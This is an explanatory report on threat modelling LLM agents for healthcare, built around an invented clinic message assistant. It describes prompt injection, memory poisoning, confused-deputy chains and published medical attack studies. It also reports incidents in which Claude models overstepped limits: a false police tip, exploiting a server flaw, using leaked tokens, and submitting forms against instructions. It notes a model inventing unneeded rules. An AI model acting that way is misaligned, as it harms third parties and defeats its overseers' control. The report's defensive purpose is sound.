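# Threat modelling for LLM agents before deployment, with healthcare as the main case

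## What is threat modelling, and what is an LLM agent?

Threat modelling is the structured analysis of a system's design to find what could go wrong, decide what to do about it and check the result. Microsoft had a written method for its own products by 1999, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since promoted the practice among makers of medical devices. Threat modelling requires people who know how the system should run and a description of the system, usually a drawing, but not a finished product. An LLM agent is software in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, chooses steps and calls tools to reach a goal, often keeping memory between steps. A hospital that wants an agent to handle patients' messages can therefore threat-model it before anyone writes the code.

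### The four questions

Most threat modelling today follows four questions from Adam Shostack, who was in charge of threat modelling in Microsoft's development process in 2008. Shostack and fourteen other practitioners adopted them in the *What is threat modeling?* section of the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short statement of shared principles.

1. "What are we working on?" The team describes the system: its parts, the people who use it and the data that moves between them.
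2. "What can go wrong?" The team goes through that description looking for threats, usually with a checklist, because unaided brainstorming misses things.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" Each threat gets a response. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, gives the order of preference there: redesign the system, apply a standard protection such as an access list, devise a special protection (with caution), or accept the risk under a stated policy.
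4. "Did we do a good enough job?" The team checks, among other things, that the drawing matches the system and that no threat lacks a response.

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, words the last question without "enough". The Manifesto's version, which includes it, is more realistic, since no team can show that its list of threats is complete. Teams also don't answer the questions strictly in order. If a threat fits nowhere on the drawing, the drawing is usually missing something, and the team goes back and adds it.

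Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, describe 20 projects that Toreon, a Belgian company specialising in threat modelling, carried out for nine customers between 2014 and 2019. Each project began with a meeting to agree the scope. The participants, typically around ten people from business owners to developers, then drew the system on a whiteboard, and an expert finished the drawing afterwards. In a further session, the group searched the drawing for threats. The expert analysed and ranked what they found, a colleague checked the result, and everyone met to review it. The experts spent an average of about 69 hours on each project, with a standard deviation of 32. Yskout and colleagues still call the field immature, because so much depends on the experience of the people taking part.

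### Threat, vulnerability, attack and risk

"Threat", "vulnerability" and "attack" have separate meanings in security, though even specialists blur them. Shostack notes that some people use "threat" to mean the attacker and others use it to mean the thing that might go wrong. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) defines a threat as any potential occurrence, malicious or not, that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources. A vulnerability is a characteristic of the system that makes the threat possible. An attack is a malicious intruder's action that exploits vulnerabilities to bring the threat about.

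Risk also involves a judgement of size. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes risk as typically a function of the harm that would follow if an event occurred and the likelihood that it will occur. That likelihood combines the chance that someone or something sets the event off with the chance that the event, once under way, does harm.

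Suppose a shared computer on a hospital ward stays logged in all day. The threat is an unauthorized change to a patient's allergy record. The vulnerability is the open session, and the attack is a visitor sitting down and editing the record. To assess the risk, the hospital has to judge how likely this attack is on that ward and how badly a wrong allergy entry could hurt someone.

A tired nurse could do the same damage as the visitor by typing into the wrong patient's record through the open session. NIST counts human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as sources of threat, along with hostile acts. This wider definition suits agents because they can do damage through their own mistakes as well as when an attacker prompts them.

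### Data flow diagrams and trust boundaries

The usual answer to the first question is a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are people and systems outside the team's control. Processes are running code. Data stores, such as files and databases, hold data. Data flows are the arrows connecting the other three. Shostack writes that Microsoft chose this notation because engineers find it easy to understand and because many attacks on software travel with the data. A typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements.

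The team also adds trust boundaries, which are lines that data or commands cross when they pass between parts the team trusts to different degrees. Shostack describes the two sides of a boundary as operating at different levels of privilege. MITRE, a US research organisation, and MDIC, a device-industry consortium, wrote the *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021) with FDA funding. According to the playbook, a login, a firewall or a lock is a good sign that a boundary belongs there, and so is any place where the organisation's own parts meet someone else's. The playbook recommends drawing a boundary as a closed dashed shape rather than a single line, because a closed shape shows clearly what lies inside.

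Their worked example is a fictional ankle monitor that helps to predict strokes. The first sketch has only three boxes: the monitor, an app on the patient's phone and a cloud service. Even this shows that the monitor has no direct connection to the cloud, so all its readings pass through a phone that the manufacturer does not control. A later version adds the clinician's computer and the app store, which can also affect the product and are also outside the manufacturer's control.

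A trust boundary records an assumption that an attacker may violate. The diagrams are also static, so they show what connects to what, but not the order of events or the states a system can be in. To show those, MITRE and MDIC suggest extra diagrams, such as charts that give each participant a lane and lay out the steps in time. Agents are harder to chart this way because the model chooses the order of steps while the agent runs.

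### STRIDE and attack trees

The best-known checklist for the second question is STRIDE, named after the initials of six kinds of threat. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg described it in a Microsoft paper dated 1 April 1999 and wanted every product team to apply it during the design phase. The paper ran in an internal company journal and, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, was not publicly available for more than a decade. The healthcare examples here follow those of MITRE and MDIC.

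| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Someone logs on with another nurse's credentials |
| Tampering | Changing data or a system without authority | Someone alters a patient's data to incorrect values |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | Someone denies that a patient received a prescribed treatment |
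| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people with no right to it | A device sends health data over an unencrypted Bluetooth link |
| Denial of service | Blocking legitimate use | A flood of bad pairing requests keeps a blood-oxygen sensor from connecting |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers beyond those the policy allows | A patient exploits a flaw in the web portal to see every patient's data |

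Teams often apply the list to each element of the diagram in turn. For an external entity, they consider only spoofing and repudiation, because they don't control how outsiders build their systems. For a process, they consider all six threats. For data stores and data flows, they consider tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. They also consider repudiation for stores that hold logs, because deleting a log removes the evidence of what happened. For the flow of readings from a bedside monitor to the patient's record, for example, they ask whether someone could alter, read or stop the readings.

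The categories overlap. For example, the portal flaw in the last row also discloses information. MITRE and MDIC advise teams to pick a good enough label and move on to the next threat. The list also reflects when and where it was made. Shostack does not claim that the element-by-element version applies everywhere, and describes it as focused on the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issued updates. Frameworks made for agents add to the list.

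An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. Some branches are alternatives, such as picking the lock or cutting the safe open. Others are steps that must be taken together, such as eavesdropping on the owner and getting the owner to say the combination. A team can attach costs to the branches to compare attacks.

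### The parts of an LLM agent

In a request for public comment, NIST (2026) describes an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists the LLM, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Separating an agent into seven parts helps with threat modelling, because an attacker can reach the parts by different routes and different people in an organisation control them.

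The model takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot look anything up or change anything. In the instructions, the developers set out the agent's task and its limits. The context is everything the model receives at a given step, including the instructions, the user's message, earlier turns of the conversation, retrieved documents and the results of previous tool calls. Memory is what the agent keeps for later. It may last for one session or, in an external store, for months.

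Tools are the functions the agent uses to affect anything outside itself, such as those that search a database, send a message or run a program. The orchestration code is ordinary software that joins the parts. It assembles the context and passes it to the model. If the model's reply names a tool, the code runs that tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the code stops it. *Agentic AI* (2025), from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, describes designs ranging from those in which developers fix the sequence of steps in code to those in which the model's output alone determines what happens next.

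The last part is the account under which the agent acts, which is easy to forget because it doesn't appear in the conversation. An agent often reaches databases and other services through a machine account or an access key, both of which OWASP groups under "non-human identities". These identities may lack the session-by-session oversight that a person's login gets. Their permissions also set the real limit on what the agent can do. If the instructions forbid the agent to open staff records but its account can open them, only the model's compliance prevents it from doing so.

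### Prompt injection

Attackers can exploit that compliance through prompt injection, which is text that a model treats as an instruction although it came from someone with no right to instruct it. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the conversation. In the indirect form, the text arrives inside a document, a web page or a tool result, and the attacker may never touch the system. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate, and the model does so.

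Greshake, Endres and colleagues drew attention to indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They observe that people had previously assumed the user was doing the prompting. They planted instructions in data that an application was likely to retrieve, and showed that the attack worked against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications.

Prompt injection works because an LLM receives instructions and data as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. A sentence in a CV enters that sequence in the same way as a sentence from the developer. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that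 the database never executes the data. An LLM has no equivalent separation. Training a model to favour its instructions, or marking which passages are data, makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out. David C concluded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and that designers should rely on conventional code to limit what the system can do. They should plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

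In their 1999 paper, Kohnfelder and Garg set out six categories of threat and also warned about administrators who open documents from untrusted sources while logged in with full rights. An agent that reads strangers' letters while using an account with broad access is in much the same position.

### The clinic message assistant

The rest of this report uses an invented agent, the clinic message assistant, as its worked example. The assistant reads the messages that patients send through an outpatient clinic's web portal and the referral letters from other practices. It can search every patient's data in the electronic health record (EHR), the clinic's system for storing clinical data, and it remembers earlier conversations. It drafts replies, which a clerk approves before they go out, and books appointments without anyone's approval.

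On a data flow diagram, the patients, the referring practices and the clerk are external entities. The model and its orchestration code are processes, and the EHR, the memory and the appointment book are data stores. Trust boundaries separate the assistant from the portal and from the incoming letters, because people outside the clinic write the portal messages and the letters.

The assistant's team calls it low risk because it gives no medical advice. That reason covers only what the assistant writes to patients, not what it can read or what it can change in the appointment book.

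### Why the work belongs at the design stage

Practitioners agree that the analysis should start early. The Threat Modeling Manifesto lists "early and frequent analysis" among its principles, and Margie Zuk and Penny Chase, who co-wrote the MITRE playbook, gave device makers the same advice in the trade magazine 24x7. Their recommendation is based on experience and a simple argument about cost, not on measured savings.

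The argument for threat modelling early is that the best answer to a threat is often a different design, and a design is easiest to change before it is built. Suppose the clinic's team decides that the assistant should search only the record of the patient whose message it is answering. Before the build, they need to relabel one arrow on the diagram and request an account with narrower access. After launch, they need to change the EHR permissions and the orchestration code, test the system again, and talk to clerks who have come to rely on the wider search. David C passes on a related rule of thumb: when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the step that reads a referral letter would have no access to the EHR search or the booking tool. The team can add that separation to a diagram in an afternoon, but adding it to a finished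 agent would mean restructuring the agent.

Some threat-modelling findings are reasons not to build the agent. David C writes that if a system's security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after every protection is in place, the system may not be a good use for an LLM. By Toreon's figures, a team that finds this out at the design stage has used about 69 hours of an expert's time and held a few meetings.

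## What changes when software holds broad context and acts on its own?

A data flow diagram of the clinic message assistant looks like that of an ordinary web application, but teams can't safely read it with the assumptions they usually make, which hold only for ordinary software: that text from outside is only data, that the same input gives the same output, and that the developers wrote every path through the program. Microsoft's February 2026 guide, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, attributes the difference to nondeterminism, a bias towards following instructions, and the way tools and memory expand the system. Its list leaves out permissions, which matter at least as much because an agent often has more rights than the person it serves.

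### Instructions and data share one stream

An LLM receives instructions and data as a single sequence of text, so any arrow that carries text to the model can also carry commands. When the team applies STRIDE to the arrow that brings referral letters into the clinic, they ask whether someone could alter, read or stop the letters. With an LLM assistant, they also have to ask what a letter could make the assistant do. The answer depends on tools elsewhere on the diagram, so a team that goes through the elements one at a time can miss it.

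Microsoft treats the code that assembles the prompt as a security boundary because assumptions about trust build up there unnoticed. Suppose the assistant summarises a referral letter and passes the summary to the step that drafts a reply. The summary looks trustworthy on the diagram because it comes from one of the clinic's own processes, but a stranger wrote the letter. Models that read images can also take instructions from them, so the photographs that patients attach to their messages are part of the attack surface too.

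Some teams dismiss prompt injection because they misunderstand the term. Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined it, complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that many people take it to mean tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing. Willison calls that jailbreaking and considers it a separate issue. A team that confuses the two could easily decide that an assistant for booking appointments is at little risk.

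### Behaviour varies between runs

An agent can handle the same message correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, even if the software hasn't changed. If the clinic's assistant answers 200 messages each working day and makes a serious mistake in one out of every 1,000, it will make about one such mistake a week. A team that tries 100 realistic messages before launch has about a 10% chance of seeing the mistake, and would need about 3,000 messages to raise that chance to 95%. The team therefore learns little about rare failures from a clean test, which is why Microsoft advises teams to rank threats by impact first.

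Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, finds rare behaviour by running its evaluation tasks hundreds to thousands of times, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. Few clinics could do the same for every change to an assistant.

Variation also helps attackers, who can reword a message and try again. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who sent 14 differently worded letters would have a better than even chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer.

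### Tools combine in ways nobody designed

In a conventional program the developers fix the order in which functions run, but an agent's model picks the order as it goes. With five tools and at most four calls per task, there are 780 possible sequences, not counting differences in what the agent passes to each tool.

OWASP warns that an agent can bypass the intended controls by chaining tools together, even if every tool enforces its own restrictions. For example, it might leak sensitive data by fetching it with one tool and including it in a reply that the user can see, even though each call is legitimate on its own.

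Willison describes a longer attack chain, which PromptArmor demonstrated against Google's programming tool Antigravity. The attack text was in one-pixel type on a web page containing a software integration guide. It led Google's Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace, then send them out by having a second agent open a malicious site in a browser.

The clinic's design could contain a similar chain. Suppose the booking tool has a free-text field for the reason for a visit, and the appointment system emails this text to the patient as a confirmation. The assistant could then search the EHR, write what it finds in the booking and have the appointment system send it without the clerk reviewing it. The team may miss this path if it believes that the clerk's approval of every reply covers all outgoing patient data. To find it, the team has to follow data from the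 EHR through the booking tool to every point where it could leave.

### Memory carries an influence forward

When an assistant has memory, an attack can take effect long after it arrives. OWASP calls this memory poisoning when it is deliberate. For example, a referral letter in March might include a false note that a certain practice wants copies of test results sent to a new address. The assistant saves the note. In June, another of that practice's patients asks about a result, and the assistant retrieves the note and adds the address to its draft. The clerk sees an address that seems to come from the clinic's own files. Anyone who investigates the June conversation will find no hostile message in it.

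A team can limit the damage by recording where each memory came from and keeping one patient's memories out of another patient's conversations. Microsoft recommends that systems signal when untrusted data has influenced an output. An agent with memory must keep that signal for as long as it keeps the memory.

Agents can also give themselves bad instructions without an attacker. According to Anthropic's Edwin Arbus, Claude may make up extra rules during a long task and keep following them when they no longer help, as Infobae reported in *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic ante quejas* (2026). Anthropic had seen this in two of its models and in its internal work. As a stopgap, it suggests asking Claude to review the rules and drop those it no longer needs. Arbus was describing long tasks within a single session. If an agent saved such a rule to permanent memory,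 the rule could affect every later patient.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights on their behalf. In OWASP's example, an agent has permission to query a database, and an attacker who could not run a privileged query directly persuades the agent to run it. The database accepts the query because it comes from an account with the right permissions.

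The clinic's assistant acts on behalf of every patient who writes to it. A patient who logs in to the portal can see only their own record, but the assistant's account can search all of them. If a patient asks about a neighbour's test results, the EHR will let the assistant retrieve them. The only remaining protections are the model's compliance with its instructions and the clerk who reads the draft.

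The usual remedy is to make the agent act with the user's rights. In Help Net Security's *Engineering trust*, a security lead for Fitbit's personal health coach recommends that every action carry the identity of the user who started it. A manipulated agent could then do only what the user could already do. This works well for portal messages but less well for referral letters, because the outside doctor who wrote the letter has no account at the clinic. If the assistant processes the letter under the clerk's identity, it gains all the clerk's rights, which may cover every patient. The team would have to create a narrower identity for that step, with access only to the referred patient's record.

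### Broad context as a risk in itself

Suppose the clinic has 20,000 patients. If the assistant can open only the record of the patient whose message it is answering, a malicious message exposes at most one record, which may well be the attacker's own. If the assistant can search the whole EHR, the same message could expose up to 20,000. The attacker needs no extra skill to reach the other records, because the team gave the assistant's account permission to open them.

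Wide access also gives attackers more places to plant instructions. Willison notes that tools for reading private data, such as email tools, often bring in strangers' text too. An EHR has the same problem because it contains scanned letters, outside reports and forms that patients filled in. An assistant that searches the whole EHR could find a planted instruction in one patient's record while answering another patient's message.

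Harmless facts can also add up to a sensitive one. Suppose the appointment book shows a patient coming in every 21 days, with a blood test the day before each visit. The patient has also sent messages asking which entrance is closest to the infusion unit and requesting a letter to an employer about absences. No single item gives a diagnosis, but together they strongly suggest chemotherapy. If the patient's son, who helps with bookings, asks the agent why there are so many appointments, a helpful and accurate answer could reveal the cancer. This could happen without an attack, and hiding the diagnosis field would not prevent it.

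To find this threat, the team has to ask what someone could work out from all the data stores together. Checking each store separately will miss it, because each one contains only ordinary items. A clerk may have the same access as the agent but seldom has a reason to open everything at once, whereas the agent may gather whatever its search returns.

Narrower access makes some legitimate requests harder to handle. When a mother writes about her child's appointment, the assistant needs to open the child's record, which a strict limit of one record per message would prevent. The clinic could add family links that staff have checked, but that takes more work than granting a general search. The extra work is a large part of why teams grant broad access.

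### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025, Willison published a simple test for whether an agent has what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent fetch the private data and send it out. Willison advises avoiding the combination entirely, and his advice is mainly for people who connect tools from different sources themselves. His post lists 17 cases in commercial products since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out.

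That route can be hard to spot. Willison counts loading an image or giving the user a link to click as external communication, because a web address can carry stolen data. The clinic's assistant clearly has access to private data and untrusted content. Whether it can also communicate externally depends on details such as the confirmation emails, and on whether the clerk would notice a link with a patient's data encoded in its address.

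The trifecta covers only data theft. If a forged letter makes the assistant cancel all of Monday's appointments, patients miss their care, but the test gives no warning because no data leaves the clinic.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which followed in October and credits Willison's idea, covers more. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta holds that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

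- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Under the rule, an agent that needs all three must not work autonomously; its actions need a person's approval or another reliable check. An agent may also switch from one pair to another during a session. For instance, it may browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The rule takes only minutes to apply, so it also suits a first sorting of projects by risk.

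Meta's rule covers the forged-letter attack because "change state" includes cancelling an appointment. The assistant reads outsiders' text, has access to the EHR and changes bookings without approval, so the clinic's present design violates the rule. The team might respond by giving bookings to a separate agent that reads letters but cannot open the EHR. That agent still reads outsiders' text (A) and changes state (C), but it has B only if the team considers the appointment book a sensitive system. If the team decides it isn't, the new design complies with the rule, even though a forged letter can still cancel all of Monday's appointments.

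Memory creates another gap, because Meta counts properties within a session and describes a new session as one with a fresh context window. If the agent loads old memories into the new session, they can bring in untrusted text from an earlier one. A team that applies the rule should count memory as an untrustworthy input unless the team controls what goes into it.

Human approval can also fail, and Meta warns about users who confirm blindly. A clerk who spent one minute on each of 200 drafts a day would need more than three hours, so some clerks will start to skim.

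Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle of granting only the access a task needs. It acknowledges that the rule does not protect against excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes. For example, an assistant that reads only trusted text can still confuse two patients with the same surname and move the wrong appointment.

### Autonomy and harm with no attacker

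Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes a series of such failures. Its Claude models had acted on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, in ways nobody had asked for. Anthropic sorted the behaviour into four categories: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a tool.

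In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. The tip said that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a suspect. The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Claude's instructions had prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

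Most of the other cases were what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several. After getting an error from a university's public analysis tool, Claude Mythos Preview found a script on the server that returned any file on request. It used the script to copy its source code, found a flaw in that code and ran its calculations on the university's machine. Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every browser, and used them to query the map's server directly. In another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it wrongly assumed that another confirmation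 page would follow.

Anthropic found these cases by reviewing transcripts long after the events. In July it had begun to review transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, and this uncovered more serious incidents, in which models broke into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some of the relevant ones. The next covered roughly 481 million. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic later extended the review to tests that use live websites and to its own staff's use of Claude. It discovered the police tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7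 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic judges that the cases in the October report had minimal real-world impact. The White House spoke more harshly of "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, as Shirin Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Both descriptions can be accurate, because luck and the police website's spam filter helped keep the impact low.

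A threat model made at the design stage could have listed these events. Microsoft suggests asking which actions a system should never take. For an agent that carries out invented tasks on live web pages, one obvious answer is submitting a false form to a real organisation. The team could then have blocked submissions in the code that runs the browser. An instruction would have been weaker, since Haiku 4.5 submitted forms even when its instructions told it to stop. A team would also normally write the assumption "the test environment has no internet access" beside a trust boundary and then check it.

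Nobody could have predicted the route through the university's server, which depended on a flaw that the university had presumably missed. The outcome was easier to foresee, and a team that had written down "runs commands on someone else's computer" could have restricted the agent to approved sites without knowing how it might get in. Such outcomes are much easier to write down in hindsight, though, and Anthropic's cases don't show that a team would have done so in time.

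Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, so design reviewers should ask what the agent will do when it cannot finish. At the clinic, a patient may want an appointment this week when the diary is full. The assistant could say so, but it could also take a slot held for emergencies or move another patient. If the booking tool permits all three, the clinic is relying on the model to say that the diary is full. Anthropic has published other test cases in which agents altered records or mislabelled transcripts, and offers them as material for threat models. A clinic whose agent can write to the EHR has good reason to start with the cases of altered records.

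### How much of this is new?

Security specialists can fairly say they have seen most of this before. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection. Microsoft writes of "familiar risks in unfamiliar forms", and OWASP describes threats to agents as either new or variations on existing ones. The confused deputy problem is decades older than LLMs. In Anthropic's cases, too, some of the weaknesses were ordinary flaws in other people's websites, such as a map that exposes working tokens to every visitor.

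The objection holds for most of the remedies. Least privilege, lists of approved destinations, separate identities and good logs all predate agents, and they would protect the clinic better than any product made specially for AI. Microsoft also exaggerates the contrast when it claims that traditional threat modelling assumes risks can be completely mitigated, because its own teams could accept a risk under a stated policy in 2008.

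The objection is weaker for prompt injection itself, because developers have a dependable fix for SQL injection but not for prompt injection. It is weakest for persistence, because an ordinary program that meets an error stops or follows a path a developer wrote, whereas Claude Mythos Preview found its own way into a server after meeting one. The nearest older comparison is an overeager employee who bends the rules to get a job done, and organisations have long managed such people with supervision and limited access. STRIDE gives a team little help here, because its categories mostly describe people doing things they aren't authorised to do, and the clinic's assistant is fully authorised to move appointments. For each tool, the team needs to ask separately what damage the agent could do by using it as permitted, but at the wrong time or for the wrong patient.

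## Which attacks on healthcare AI have been shown to work?

The clinic's forged referral letters are a made-up example, but researchers have made similar attacks work against medical models and agents. Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratory tests, which show that an attack is possible but not that anyone has carried it out. The best-documented attack on a live product was against an office assistant from Microsoft, and the healthcare incidents that journalists have reported involved no attacker.

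### Hidden text in images and messages

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports an early experiment with 18 images of confirmed cancers, from CT scans to skin photographs. The researchers planted an instruction to describe the organ as healthy in the accompanying prompt, in the image itself or in the image before it, sometimes in lettering too small or faint for a person to notice. Across 594 attacks, the success rate was 33% for Claude 3 Opus, 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51% for Reka Core and 67% for GPT-4o. Each rate is the increase in the share of lesions missed. GPT-4o, for example, missed 22% without an attack and 89% with one. All four models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date. Attackers can still get images to a model, because hospitals receive scans from outside providers and the clinic's patients attach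 photographs to their messages.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, hid text in patients' messages instead. They ran 12 scripted consultations three times on each of three lightweight commercial models, with and without hidden text in one message. The models gave an unsafe or unsuitable recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without hidden text. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did so in all 36 of their attacked dialogues, and Claude 3 Haiku in 30 of 36. The recommendations were not equally dangerous, since 45 of the attacked dialogues promoted red ginseng.

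The same researchers then tried to make three flagship models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four. With so few runs, even a perfect score is statistically compatible with a true rate just under 50%. The test also assumed a powerful attacker, whose malicious code in the patient's browser changed the message before it was sent. That code could instead change the reply on the patient's screen, whichever model the clinic had chosen. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models accept fabricated medical evidence than that this particular attack is likely.

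### Persuasive text in records and documents

The success of an attack depends heavily on whether it arrives in the user's question or in a document, such as a referral letter sent to the clinic's assistant. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) tested both routes on 13 open models, including the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with about 130 attack cases per model. They graded each reply for clinical harm from 0 to 4 and counted grades 3 and 4 as severe. Between 64.2% and 98.5% of replies were severe when the attack was in the question, compared with 1.6% to 64.1% when it was in a retrieved document.

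A success rate alone would hide much of that difference. Under document attacks, Qwen 2.5 32B gave replies of grade 2 or above in 59.4% of cases but severely harmful ones in only 1.6%. The higher rates may be somewhat inflated, because another LLM graded the replies and the researchers counted its unreadable grades, more than a quarter of the total, as unsafe. They also gave the model the poisoned document every time, so the figures don't account for the chance that a search would miss it.

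Newer models can still be misled by text added to a patient record. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested eight kinds of attack on 591 exam-style cases, each adding one passage to the end of the record. The tests covered single models and two systems in which several LLM agents discuss a case before deciding. The added passage switched 22% to 29% of previously correct answers to the attacker's chosen wrong option with Qwen3.8-27B, and 52% to 61% with Llama-3.3-70B. Discussion among agents gave no consistent protection because they had all read the same record. In one of the systems, when it used Llama, most of the agents agreed on a wrong answer for about a fifth of the clean records and almost two thirds of the attacked ones.

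The most troubling attack in this study was a note that attributed the wrong decision to a team of specialists. It read like ordinary clinical text and contained no instructions, so a filter that looks for commands would not catch it. In one of the multi-agent systems, the attack succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, even against the best existing defence. The equivalent for the clinic would be a letter stating that a consultant has agreed to postpone a patient's appointment. The assistant could not tell from the wording whether the consultant had agreed.

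When Sakib and colleagues asked the deceived model separately whether the patient's findings supported the passage, it rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of cases. They used this result to build a defence that checks every clinical judgement in the record against the symptoms and test results and removes the unsupported ones. The defence cut the attack's success rate to between 4% and 7% and barely affected accuracy on clean records. It would offer less protection in the example of the clinic's postponed appointment, because symptoms and test results can't show whether two doctors spoke to each other.

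### Poisoned training data and knowledge bases

An attacker can also tamper with a model's training data before the agent exists. Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that replacing 0.001% of the text in a training set with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors, although their scores on standard tests stayed the same. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* covers attacks made later, when someone trains a finished model further on specialised data. A clinic that rents a commercial model can't inspect either stage. Its team can only record the assumption that the supplier's training data is sound and avoid choosing a model on test scores alone.

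A knowledge base, such as a folder of treatment guidelines that the agent searches, is easier to protect because the clinic decides who may edit it. Attackers don't necessarily need to know what users will ask. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) targets systems that retrieve both medical images and text, without relying on any particular question. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) notes that injection can follow from ordinary data tampering or SQL injection. The tampering question in STRIDE therefore already covers part of this threat.

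### False entries in an agent's memory

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an agent that answers staff's questions by writing database queries. The agent ran on GPT-4 and kept one memory for all its users. The attacker could only ask questions and read the answers, as any user could.

The attack has three stages. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false claim that A's data is now stored under patient B's number. The agent accepts the claim, answers from B's data and saves the exchange as an example for later. The attacker then repeats the question, including less of the claim each time, until the saved question looks harmless but the saved reasoning still directs the agent to B's data. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent looks up similar past exchanges and copies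 their reasoning.

The attack succeeded in 57% of test questions on the MIMIC-III hospital dataset, where the aim was to swap patients, and in 90% on the eICU hospital dataset, where the aim was to swap one drug for another. Each figure covers nine pairs of patients or drugs, with 30 test questions per pair.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, suspected that an empty memory made the attack too easy. With no earlier records, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. With six legitimate records stored, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

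That is a large drop, but the two experiments differed. Sunil and colleagues used one pair of patients, 50 wordings of the attack and two poisoned questions per attempt, whereas Dong and colleagues planted up to 15 poisoned records for each pair. Dong and colleagues also varied the number of legitimate questions. When they raised it from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III but stayed at or above 82% on eICU. Legitimate records therefore offer some protection, but not reliably. An agent is probably most vulnerable in its first weeks, when it has few of these records.

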